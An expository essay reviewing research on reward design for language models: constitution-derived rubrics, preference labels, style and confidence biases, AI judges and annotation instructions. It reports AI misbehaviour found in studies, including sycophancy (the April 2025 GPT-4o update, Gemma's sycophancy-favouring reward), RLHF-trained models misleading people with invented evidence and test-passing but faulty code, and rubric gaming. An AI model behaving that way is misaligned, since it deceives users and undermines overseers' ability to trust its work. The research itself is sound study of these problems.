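Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI also publishes a specification for its models. Such documents state what a company wants, but even detailed ones leave open how much weight each principle should get when two conflict. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to make those weights explicit. They used Claude's constitution to train three open models (Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS), so their results concern the method rather than how Anthropic trains Claude.

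They first had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution into 329 criteria, each with a quotation from the document, a definition and a scoring scale. About 60 per cent came from the sections on avoiding harm and being helpful. Each criterion had to cover one behaviour, and a higher score always had to mean more of it, so overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback have separate criteria. They used 89 of the criteria in the experiments, mostly ones that distinguished the replies they were studying.

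Next, the model they planned to train scored a set of varied replies on all 89 criteria. It then read the full constitution and picked the reply that fitted it best, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The researchers defined each reply's reward as the weighted sum of its scores, and looked for the weights that best predicted the rankings. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings by making each reply's chance of being picked next proportional to exp(reward). If three replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67 per cent chance of coming top, and the second then has a 73 per cent chance of beating the third.

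Finally, the researchers changed some of the weights by hand, selected the reply with the highest reward for each prompt, and trained the model to imitate those replies.

### A reward for sycophancy

Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit what the user wants to hear. But the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings had a positive weight on sycophancy, meaning that Gemma tended to rank more sycophantic replies higher after accounting for the other criteria. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma may have picked up this tendency from human preference data, which can also reward sycophancy, or it may have applied the constitution badly.

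Because praise can be deserved, Gaebler and colleagues measured sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from each prompt, having the model answer again, and scoring how far its assessment had moved. They tested the trained models by asking them to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once when the user said they liked it and once when the user said they didn't.

The main remedy was to subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward before selecting replies. This substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank for written arguments. Some of the gap remained even with a strong penalty, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

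The researchers also refitted the reward so that criteria for good behaviour could have only zero or positive weights, and criteria for bad behaviour only zero or negative ones. The rankings could then determine how much a criterion mattered but not reverse its sign. Repeating the experiments starting from this reward gave similar results. If the labels would otherwise give sycophancy a positive weight, such a rule will usually set that weight to exactly zero. The reward then neither encourages nor discourages sycophancy, so a developer who wants to discourage it still has to add a penalty.

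Fixing the signs also requires agreement about which behaviour is good. Gaebler and colleagues left the signs free for two criteria, one for arguing the liberal side of a question and one for arguing the conservative side. In the fever case, everyone would want a positive weight on accuracy, but parents would disagree about the sign for "mentions fairness to other families".

Another experiment tested whether a rubric can limit the effect of bad labels. The researchers altered preferences between job recommendations so that a growing share matched gender stereotypes, then fitted both ordinary reward models and rubric rewards to them. Models trained with the ordinary reward models gave increasingly stereotyped advice, even when they recommended films. Models trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently but none for which jobs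 suit which sex, so the rubric rewards could not learn the stereotype directly from the labels. For the same reason, they would not learn anything useful that the rubric had left out.

### Who chooses the principles

Someone has to write the principles and set the weights, and at present the company usually does. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, all three models became more helpful and more harmful. They say their method can't determine how far to raise the weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several AI models propose the criteria and another step merges them, so the company doesn't have to choose each one.

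One reply is that a company could have a representative sample of the public vote on the principles and promise in advance to follow the result, which would meet Coyne's conditions for authority. This need not be too expensive. A thousand people voting on 50 principles would give 50,000 votes, fewer than the 65,000 comparisons that OpenAI's researchers collected for summaries alone. Voters could also see what they were deciding, whereas an annotator who chooses between two responses about a fever can't know what the model will learn from the choice.

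Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that votes on principles would have the same weakness as labels. Nearly everyone will agree that an AI should be helpful or should respect autonomy, often without having thought about it. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might also get different levels of support, although the researchers consider them equivalent. They suggest forcing people to make trade-offs. A panel could decide, for example, whether a model should mention fairness to other families when the parent can't miss work. This would better test what people value, but the more concrete the questions become, the more they resemble the comparisons that principles were supposed to replace.

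### AI judges and human labels

Replacing annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove their influence, because developers often train the judge on human labels. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba examined how well this training works for judges that write a critique of two replies before choosing one. Developers usually reward these judges for making the same choice as a human annotator. Because there are only two options, a judge can often choose correctly for a bad reason.

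In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge calls both answers factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first answer, but because the second contains historical errors. The judge earns its reward even though it has treated a factual matter as one of style.

Wang and colleagues compared the judges' critiques with human ones and found that, for several leading models, 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. The measure counts a good reason as wrong if the human didn't mention it, so the true rates may be lower. The judges made better choices when the researchers also rewarded them for matching the main points of the human critique. This suggests that human judgements remain useful for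 training AI judges, provided that people give their reasons.

Changing the AI judge can change the trained model even when the rubric stays the same, as *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* found. A published constitution or rubric therefore isn't enough for outsiders to work out what a company is rewarding. Gaebler and colleagues had each model score, rank and then learn from its own judgements, so a blind spot in the model could affect every step.

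### What a rubric leaves out

Training a model on a rubric doesn't directly reward it for anything the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a particular medical fact. During training, replies went from meeting 27.6 per cent of these criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, but they did worse on criteria about what to avoid. The model had learned to write longer replies packed with claims. An AI judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

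Safety criteria were just as easy to satisfy superficially. If a rubric rewards advice to consult a doctor, a model can add the same sentence to every reply without considering whether this child needs to see one. As with Sparrow's rules, asking a more general question revealed what the list had missed, so overall preferences are still worth collecting as a test even if developers no longer train on them.

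Rubrics may also improve style more easily than substance. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on requests that each came with about seven expert-written criteria. The model improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, but still failed to meet some criteria for content and facts. Its average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell.

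Developers can revise a rubric as training exposes its gaps. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to change the criteria and their weights, while keeping the original requirements. The study also tested judges by deleting the passage that had earned a reply credit for a criterion, and sometimes the judge still gave the credit. Rewriting the criterion would not fix this, because the judge was rewarding content that was no longer there.

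## Whether style changes judgements of accuracy

An annotator asked only whether the facts in Reply B are correct may be readier to believe them because the reply is warm and well laid out. If so, asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully remove the influence of taste, and an AI judge trained on her answers could learn the same mistake. Researchers have looked for this effect by changing the tone of replies, analysing large collections of votes and comparing people's choices with answers known to be right.

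### What an overall score captures

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists ten errors that would count against almost any reply. A reply could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or factually wrong. It could contradict itself, misstate information from the user's request, ignore the format the user asked for or refuse a reasonable request. It could also go beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call.

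Crowdworkers judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers marked which of the errors each text contained. A different group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall rating from the errors. An error's weight was the number of points it took off the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten errors had no weight, but they were so rare (under 1 per cent of texts) that people may still mind them.

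The raters may have cared little about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. Workers were paid 30 pence for rating a pair of texts and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than a minute and a half for the first task and less than three minutes for the second. Error checkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few could have looked up much in that time. They also agreed with each other least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals. Unreliable error labels would make the weight that raters gave to factual errors look smaller than it was.

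Hosking and colleagues also had the error checkers give each text an overall rating, and these ratings followed the errors more closely than the other group's did. Asking people about accuracy seems to make them give it more weight, as may have happened with the contractors who rated HelpSteer2. This is a reason to ask separate questions, even if a developer uses only the overall rating.

### Off-topic replies

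The same experiment tested whether people can judge one quality at a time. Some pairs included a distractor, a reply the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators rated the distractor lower in over 97 per cent of these pairs, so nearly all of them were paying attention.

Annotators were instructed to pass correct but irrelevant information on accuracy and mark it down only for relevance. For example, a correct recipe for sloe gin should pass on accuracy even if the user asked about bicycles. Annotators did mark the off-topic distractors down for relevance, and their answers about repetition, refusal and formatting hardly changed. But they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the distractors, although neither depends on the prompt.

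Hosking and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which annotators' bad first impression of a reply affected their other answers about it. In the fever case, a parent who disliked Reply A's scolding might also doubt the dose it gave. More precise instructions, more examples and trained annotators would probably reduce the effect, though the researchers did not test this.

### Confident replies

In a second experiment, the researchers added hidden instructions to the prompts to change the tone. Some were to be cautious and uncertain, others to be authoritative and persuasive, and two more were to use simple or complex language. This produced 1,500 new texts. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated their quality, marked errors, and scored how assertive and complex the texts were.

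A change of tone can also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers labelled 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of replies, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
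| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious replies and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The rate at which crowdworkers flagged errors was a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious replies and less than a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' answers would have learned to treat assertive replies as more likely to be accurate, even though the developer had asked only about facts.

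The researchers' labels are an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each reply. If they divided the 300 texts evenly among the five versions, each of their percentages is based on about 60 replies at most, so the rise from 12.5 to 24.6 per cent could partly be due to chance. The gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large to be explained by chance. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

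Complex language had less effect on accuracy judgements. Crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1 per cent of the simple replies and 4.4 per cent of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0 and 18.6 per cent. Complex language made repetition harder to notice, since crowdworkers found repetition in 3.2 per cent of the complex replies and the researchers found it in 15.2 per cent.

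Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had one of 0.53. Causation could run either way in both cases, because a good answer may also seem confident. Hosking and colleagues suggested that training on preferences might increase assertiveness more than quality. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality, but they called this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. They also found that Cohere's largest model sounded less assertive than others of the same quality, so assertiveness doesn't have to rise with quality.

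Other studies from the period found similar results. Crowdworkers, experts and AI judges in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* compared deliberately flawed answers and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or ungrammatical. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

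### Finding preferences without guessing them first

All these researchers chose in advance which qualities to test. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) describes a way to discover the qualities from the data.

Their method turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four for each pair. A feature is positive if the first reply has more of some quality, and negative if the second does.

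The features start out as numbers without names. To name one, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strong and suggests a description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller AI model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the model's verdicts correlate with the feature. The last step is a regression on people's choices:

P(first reply preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

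Here z is the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the curve that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a number into a probability. If β is 0.4 and the replies are otherwise evenly matched, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises the first reply's chance from 50 to about 60 per cent. Including ℓ prevents a preference for long answers from looking like a preference for lists, which tend to be long.

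Using the features alone, Movva and colleagues could predict choices better than guessing, with about two thirds of the improvement a full reward model achieves. They also checked the features against the written explanations in the Community Alignment dataset. In 60 per cent of cases, an annotator's explanation matched at least one of the four features active for that pair, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

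### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two replies in a pair differ in the relevant way. If both replies about the sick child give the same correct dose, the annotator's choice can't show how much she cares about accuracy.

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's replies came from one model prompted for diverse values, so they differed more in content. A developer can check how the replies differ before paying for any labels, because finding the measurable features requires only the replies.

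The preferences people expressed varied widely. The next table shows how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant. LMArena is a later name for Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
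| Anthropic's early data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's early data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |

The preference for assertive replies that Hosking's team found in 2023 appears in only some of these datasets. Reddit users liked definitive answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers disliked expressions of uncertainty. PRISM's annotators, who often discussed topics like abortion and religion, preferred a neutral tone to a definitive opinion but disliked replies that declined to take any position. A confident tone may make an answer about plumbing seem knowledgeable but one about abortion seem partisan.

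LMArena's users also preferred replies in which the model said it couldn't generate images to replies in which it claimed it could, but only by 3 points. Most of the models concerned probably couldn't generate images. If so, users penalised a false claim much less than they rewarded good formatting. The comparison is rough, since the replies with false claims may have had something else that users liked.

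### Reversing labels

LMArena's users voted so strongly against refusals partly because the data includes requests for harmful material. When Movva and colleagues examined the pairs of replies that scored highest on the refusal feature, one reply usually refused a toxic request correctly and the other often complied. Most users chose the reply that complied.

The researchers reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Its accuracy on other questions, such as mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the reward model.

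When the researchers reversed the labels, they replaced the users' judgement about harm with their own, which most people would accept for illegal requests. Reversing labels would be a poor way to correct for style, however, because a well formatted reply that users chose over a plain one may also have been more accurate. Reversing the label would then teach the model to prefer the less accurate reply.

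The features correlate with people's choices but don't establish why they made them. Community Alignment's annotators were 34 points less likely to choose replies that emphasised sustainability, although three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, it seemed that people had asked about something else and found sustainability irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalise replies about sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

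The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and programming, before analysing the data. Their results therefore show how much style matters when there is usually no right answer, and we need other evidence for questions that have one.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. In 2024, its researchers wondered why a small model such as GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), named after the group that ran the site, describes how they added style to the formula:

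P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄)

where s(A) and s(B) are the strengths of the two models, and each d is the difference between their replies in length or in the number of headers, lists or bold passages. The researchers divided each difference by the total for both replies, so that 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens than between replies of 500 and 520. They then put the results on a common scale. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates all the strengths and the four style weights together.

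Length had a weight of 0.249, so a one-step increase in length on the common scale would raise an even chance of winning to about 56 per cent. Lists, headers and bold type had weights of 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When the researchers left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers.

Surprisingly, Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for formatting on the same site after controlling for length. They used different sets of votes and combined headings, lists and bold type into a single feature. They also didn't control for which model wrote each reply. If the better models used more formatting, some of the 19 points came from other things those models did well.

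With all four style features in the formula, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and ChatGPT-4o stayed first. The site's researchers later added the number of emojis and the tone of the reply, as judged by an AI model. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very cheerful replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Replies in every other tone except mildly negative also beat neutral ones more often than not. Very negative replies did so 54 per cent of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

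Developers can use such preferences to gain a higher rank. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was one of the models that fell after the adjustment for tone. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They changed their policies and added the version that Meta had released to the public.

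The adjusted ranking is not a ranking by accuracy. LMSYS warned that a longer answer can have more substance, as when it works through the steps of a logic puzzle. Controlling for length then removes credit that the answer deserved. The adjusted ranking also still reflects judgements about harm, humour and anything else the formula doesn't measure.

The method is easier to defend when the feature it corrects for can't make a reply better. Voters in a newer kind of comparison slightly favoured whichever model appeared on the left, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the site began correcting for this in May 2026, again by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. A reply's position on the screen has no bearing on its quality, but many people would say that clear headings make a reply better.

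### Preferences and verified answers

A more direct test compares preferences with answers that a program can check. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used questions in general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, along with instructions whose results a program could verify. They sampled 32 answers to each from the same model and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. The paired answers therefore probably differed less in style than answers from two different models would.

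The best reward model tested picked the correct answer 69 per cent of the time on average. A rule based on length picked it 46 per cent of the time, which is slightly worse than guessing. For programming, the rule was right only 31 per cent of the time. Length was therefore not a sign of accuracy in this test, although people often prefer longer replies.

The researchers also used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes on the results from Chatbot Arena's users. The best predictor of a trained model's popularity was how often its reward model agreed with human choices, while how often the reward model picked correct answers was a weaker predictor. For example, InternLM2-20B picked correct answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the smaller InternLM2-7B. But the language model trained with InternLM2-20B was less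 popular, scoring 1173 on the site's scale against 1204.

Frick and colleagues found that adjusting users' votes for style slightly weakened the link between a language model's popularity and how well the reward model used to train it agreed with human choices. The link between popularity and the reward model's correctness didn't change, so they suggest that style may affect the correctness measure less. Their experiment tested reward models rather than annotators, mostly on exam-style questions. They judged the trained language models only by users' votes, so the results don't show whether the more popular ones were also more accurate.

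Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of AI judges with concrete measures of how well models were aligned and found no correlation.

### Sycophancy

A reply can also please a reader by agreeing with her. Suppose the parent writes that she is sure a double dose is safe. A reply that confirms this is wrong about the medicine but will probably feel warmer than a correction. Unlike tone, sycophancy changes what a reply claims, but an annotator can reward both for much the same reason.

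Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed Anthropic's early preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. They also tested people and reward models on questions containing common misconceptions. Both usually ranked truthful replies higher, but sometimes ranked a well-written reply that endorsed the misconception above one that corrected it.

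An annotator who shares the misconception will think the sycophantic reply is correct, whether or not she wants flattery. Her label is then a sincere factual judgement, so telling her to ignore tone or to value honesty would make no difference.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

If annotators reward replies that seem right, training could teach a model to make its wrong answers more persuasive. Hosking's team could only suggest this, because they compared models from different companies. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing the same model before and after training.

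People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Some answers were about a long text, and others were computer programs. After the model was trained with RLHF, people accepted its answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions about texts and 18 for the programs.

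The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. These are faults of substance as much as style, so removing bold type and cheerful phrases would not help. The time limit also matters. People with an afternoon would have caught more of the errors, but crowdworkers paid 60 pence for each pair of texts can't spend that long on them.

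### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

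OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that users' feedback can favour agreeable replies.

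A thumbs-up is the simplest overall label, and it doesn't record why the user chose it. Users are also judging replies about their own lives, so they are more tempted to favour replies that agree with them than a crowdworker reading about a stranger would be.

Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases, and it released the model because the other results were good. It later said that this was the wrong decision and that it would give such qualitative warnings more weight.

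This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward, so the other changes may have contributed as much. The account is still useful because the trial users liked the update, which means more votes of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in it.

### When style is part of quality

Defenders of overall preferences can reply that style is often a real merit. A parent with a feverish child needs to find the right dose of medicine quickly, and a heading or short list may help. Annotators could therefore be right to prefer the reply with the list. On this view, adjusting for style would penalise models for communicating well.

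The reply is convincing about usefulness, but it doesn't explain why people judged assertive responses more accurate when the researchers found more errors in them. It also doesn't mean that one layout suits everybody. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although lists were much more popular overall. That preference is legitimate, but it gives the other annotators no reason to believe what the paragraphs claim.

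Confidence is a harder case than layout because it carries information. A doctor who says "certainly" is usually more likely to be right than one who says "perhaps", so it is sensible to consider tone. But in the experiment with hidden instructions, the models sounded certain because the researchers had told them to, so their tone didn't indicate whether their answers were right. If training rewards certainty even when it is unjustified, users lose a signal that they rely on with other people. A developer who asks about accuracy could therefore also ask about confidence, and count unjustified certainty as a factual fault rather than a matter of taste.

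A researcher could test whether a clear layout informs readers or only reassures them. The researcher would show correct and incorrect replies in a plain layout to some people and in a clear layout to others, then ask whether each reply is accurate. Readers given the clear layout should accept more correct replies and fewer incorrect ones if it informs them, but more of both if it only reassures them. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

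| Layout | Correct replies accepted | Incorrect replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 40% |
| Clear, and it helps readers | 90% | 25% |
| Clear, but it only reassures them | 90% | 55% |

If half the replies are correct, readers judge 70 per cent of them rightly with the plain layout. With the clear layout, they judge 82.5 per cent rightly if it helps them tell correct replies from wrong ones, and 67.5 per cent if it only reassures them, making them more likely to accept any reply. A researcher who looked only at correct replies would see the same improvement in both cases. Wen and colleagues found an increase in wrong answers accepted, which is the kind of change reassurance would produce.

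An experiment that changes the layout of a reply has to keep the facts the same. Hosking's team used hidden instructions to change the tone, but these also altered the content, so the team had to estimate the true error rates separately. Editing a finished reply by hand avoids this problem, as the annotators did for RLHF-V when they corrected errors and left the rest of the text alone. A researcher can also measure usefulness directly by asking parents to find the dose in each version and recording how long they take and how often they get it right. Researchers can't answer these questions with votes from a public site, however many there are, because nobody assigned the styles at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials for this reason.

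A developer who can't run such experiments could at least hide most of the style from the people who check facts. Someone would list the claims from Reply B in plain sentences, and a nurse would judge the list without seeing the warm reply it came from. The list would have to keep the original expressions of doubt, since "this dose is safe" and "this dose is probably safe" are different claims. The developer could then tell other annotators which claims were wrong and have them judge the whole reply for its kindness and layout.

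## Whether factual and moral judgements can be separated

Once a nurse has checked the facts in a reply, a developer could try to derive some moral verdicts from those facts without asking anyone for a moral judgement. For example, if the girl's school requires children with a high temperature or a bad cough to stay at home, annotators could record whether she has either symptom, and a program could apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it gives harsher verdicts than people do when they apply a rule themselves.

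### Judging features and judging violations

The researchers made up four codes, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on an online forum. Each code banned three features. For example, a meal broke the rules if it was high in sugar, contained a lot of fried food or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments in which at least one banned feature was arguably present.

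They recruited 3,373 crowdworkers in the United States and Canada. Some saw an item without the rule and said whether each of the three features was present. If a worker marked any feature as present, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Other workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people judged each item in each way, and nobody did both for the same code.

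The two methods should give the same result, because an item breaks the rule if and only if it has a banned feature, but the questions about features produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two sets of answers differed significantly for 3.5 per cent of individual comments and 37.8 per cent of individual meals. Among contentious meals, on which at least a fifth of the workers judging features disagreed with the rest, the figure was 63 per cent.

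Part of the gap could arise because a worker who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If she wrongly reports that a missing feature is present 5 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she will record a violation for about 14 per cent of the items that have none. But extra chances for error can't explain why the workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

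Balagopalan and colleagues checked several other explanations. They told some workers why they were judging the features, for example to decide whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but their answers still differed from those of workers who judged whether the rule was broken. On smaller samples, it made no significant difference whether people judged the rule before or after the features, or whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

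A bad first impression led annotators in the distractor test to report more factual errors, while knowing that a verdict was at stake led annotators here to report fewer features. Asking a narrow factual question evidently doesn't guarantee an answer based only on the facts.

### The cost of a wrong verdict

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A mistake about whether a skirt is short only misdescribes the skirt, but a mistaken verdict could get someone sent home. Decision theory shows how this could work. Suppose a worker thinks the skirt is short with probability p. If she condemns the outfit, her expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong condemnation. If she excuses it, her expected cost is p times the cost of a wrong acquittal. She should therefore condemn it only if

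p > cost of wrong condemnation / (cost of wrong condemnation + cost of wrong acquittal)

If a wrong condemnation is as bad as a wrong acquittal, the threshold for finding a violation is 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. A worker who is 60 per cent sure that a skirt is short could then call it short in a survey about clothes but find no violation when she has to enforce a dress code.

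If this is what happens, a program can't compute the verdict from yes-or-no answers about features. Those answers leave out how sure the worker was, and judging how bad each mistake is relative to the other is itself normative. A developer who counts every yes as a violation has in effect decided that the two mistakes are equally bad. The researchers didn't measure anyone's confidence or how bad they considered each mistake, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

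The result probably also depends on how vague the features are. Workers had to decide what counted as "high" sugar or an "aggressive" dog, which left room for leniency. A thermometer reading of 39°C leaves much less room, so a program should apply the school's rule about temperature more faithfully than its rule about bad coughs. Balagopalan and colleagues call for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

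The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the verdicts of workers who had judged whether items broke the rule. Under all four codes, the classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more innocent items. Using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as randomising 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, switching to verdict labels improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model and keeping the feature labels improved it by 2.1 per cent.

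This test treats the workers' verdicts as correct, which a developer might dispute. A school that wants strict enforcement could prefer the harsher classifier because it thinks people are too lenient when they have to condemn someone. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before applying the rule, and point out that juries usually give a verdict without reporting their findings of fact. But a developer who wants to reproduce human verdicts has to ask for verdicts, and anyone who reuses the labels needs to know which question the annotators answered.

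### A fixed standard or the annotator's own view

A direct question about right and wrong still doesn't specify whose standard annotators should apply. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. "Prescriptive" instructions tell annotators to apply one standard written by the developers, while "descriptive" instructions ask for the annotators' own views. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for their questions about features, so the terms "fixed-standard" and "own-view" are clearer here.

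Röttger and colleagues tried both approaches on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 annotators in three groups of 20. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
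|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Fixed standard, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Fixed standard, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement within a group and, like Cohen's, corrects for chance. A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 per cent agreement, because most of the labels were the same, so the observed 74 per cent was only about 7 points above chance. The detailed guidelines made a large difference, but the short definition had no detectable effect. A developer who gives annotators a one-line definition of "harmful" will probably still collect personal opinions.

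High agreement shows that annotators applied the same standard, but that standard may still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in written guidelines because outsiders can read them and object to them. Labels that record annotators' own views are more useful for learning what people think, but they require far more annotators. Sap and colleagues, for instance, had 641 people label only 15 examples for toxicity. The choice of instructions depends on the role Coyne would give annotators. Those standing in for the designers need a fixed standard, while those taking part as members of the public need room for their own views.

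Written guidelines don't remove the difference between judging a post's features and judging whether it breaks a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that under both kinds of instruction, annotators judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a forum's policy. An annotator could agree that a post meets the definition of hate speech and still hesitate to say it breaks the forum's rules. The guidelines might therefore produce very consistent labels that still predict too many violations.

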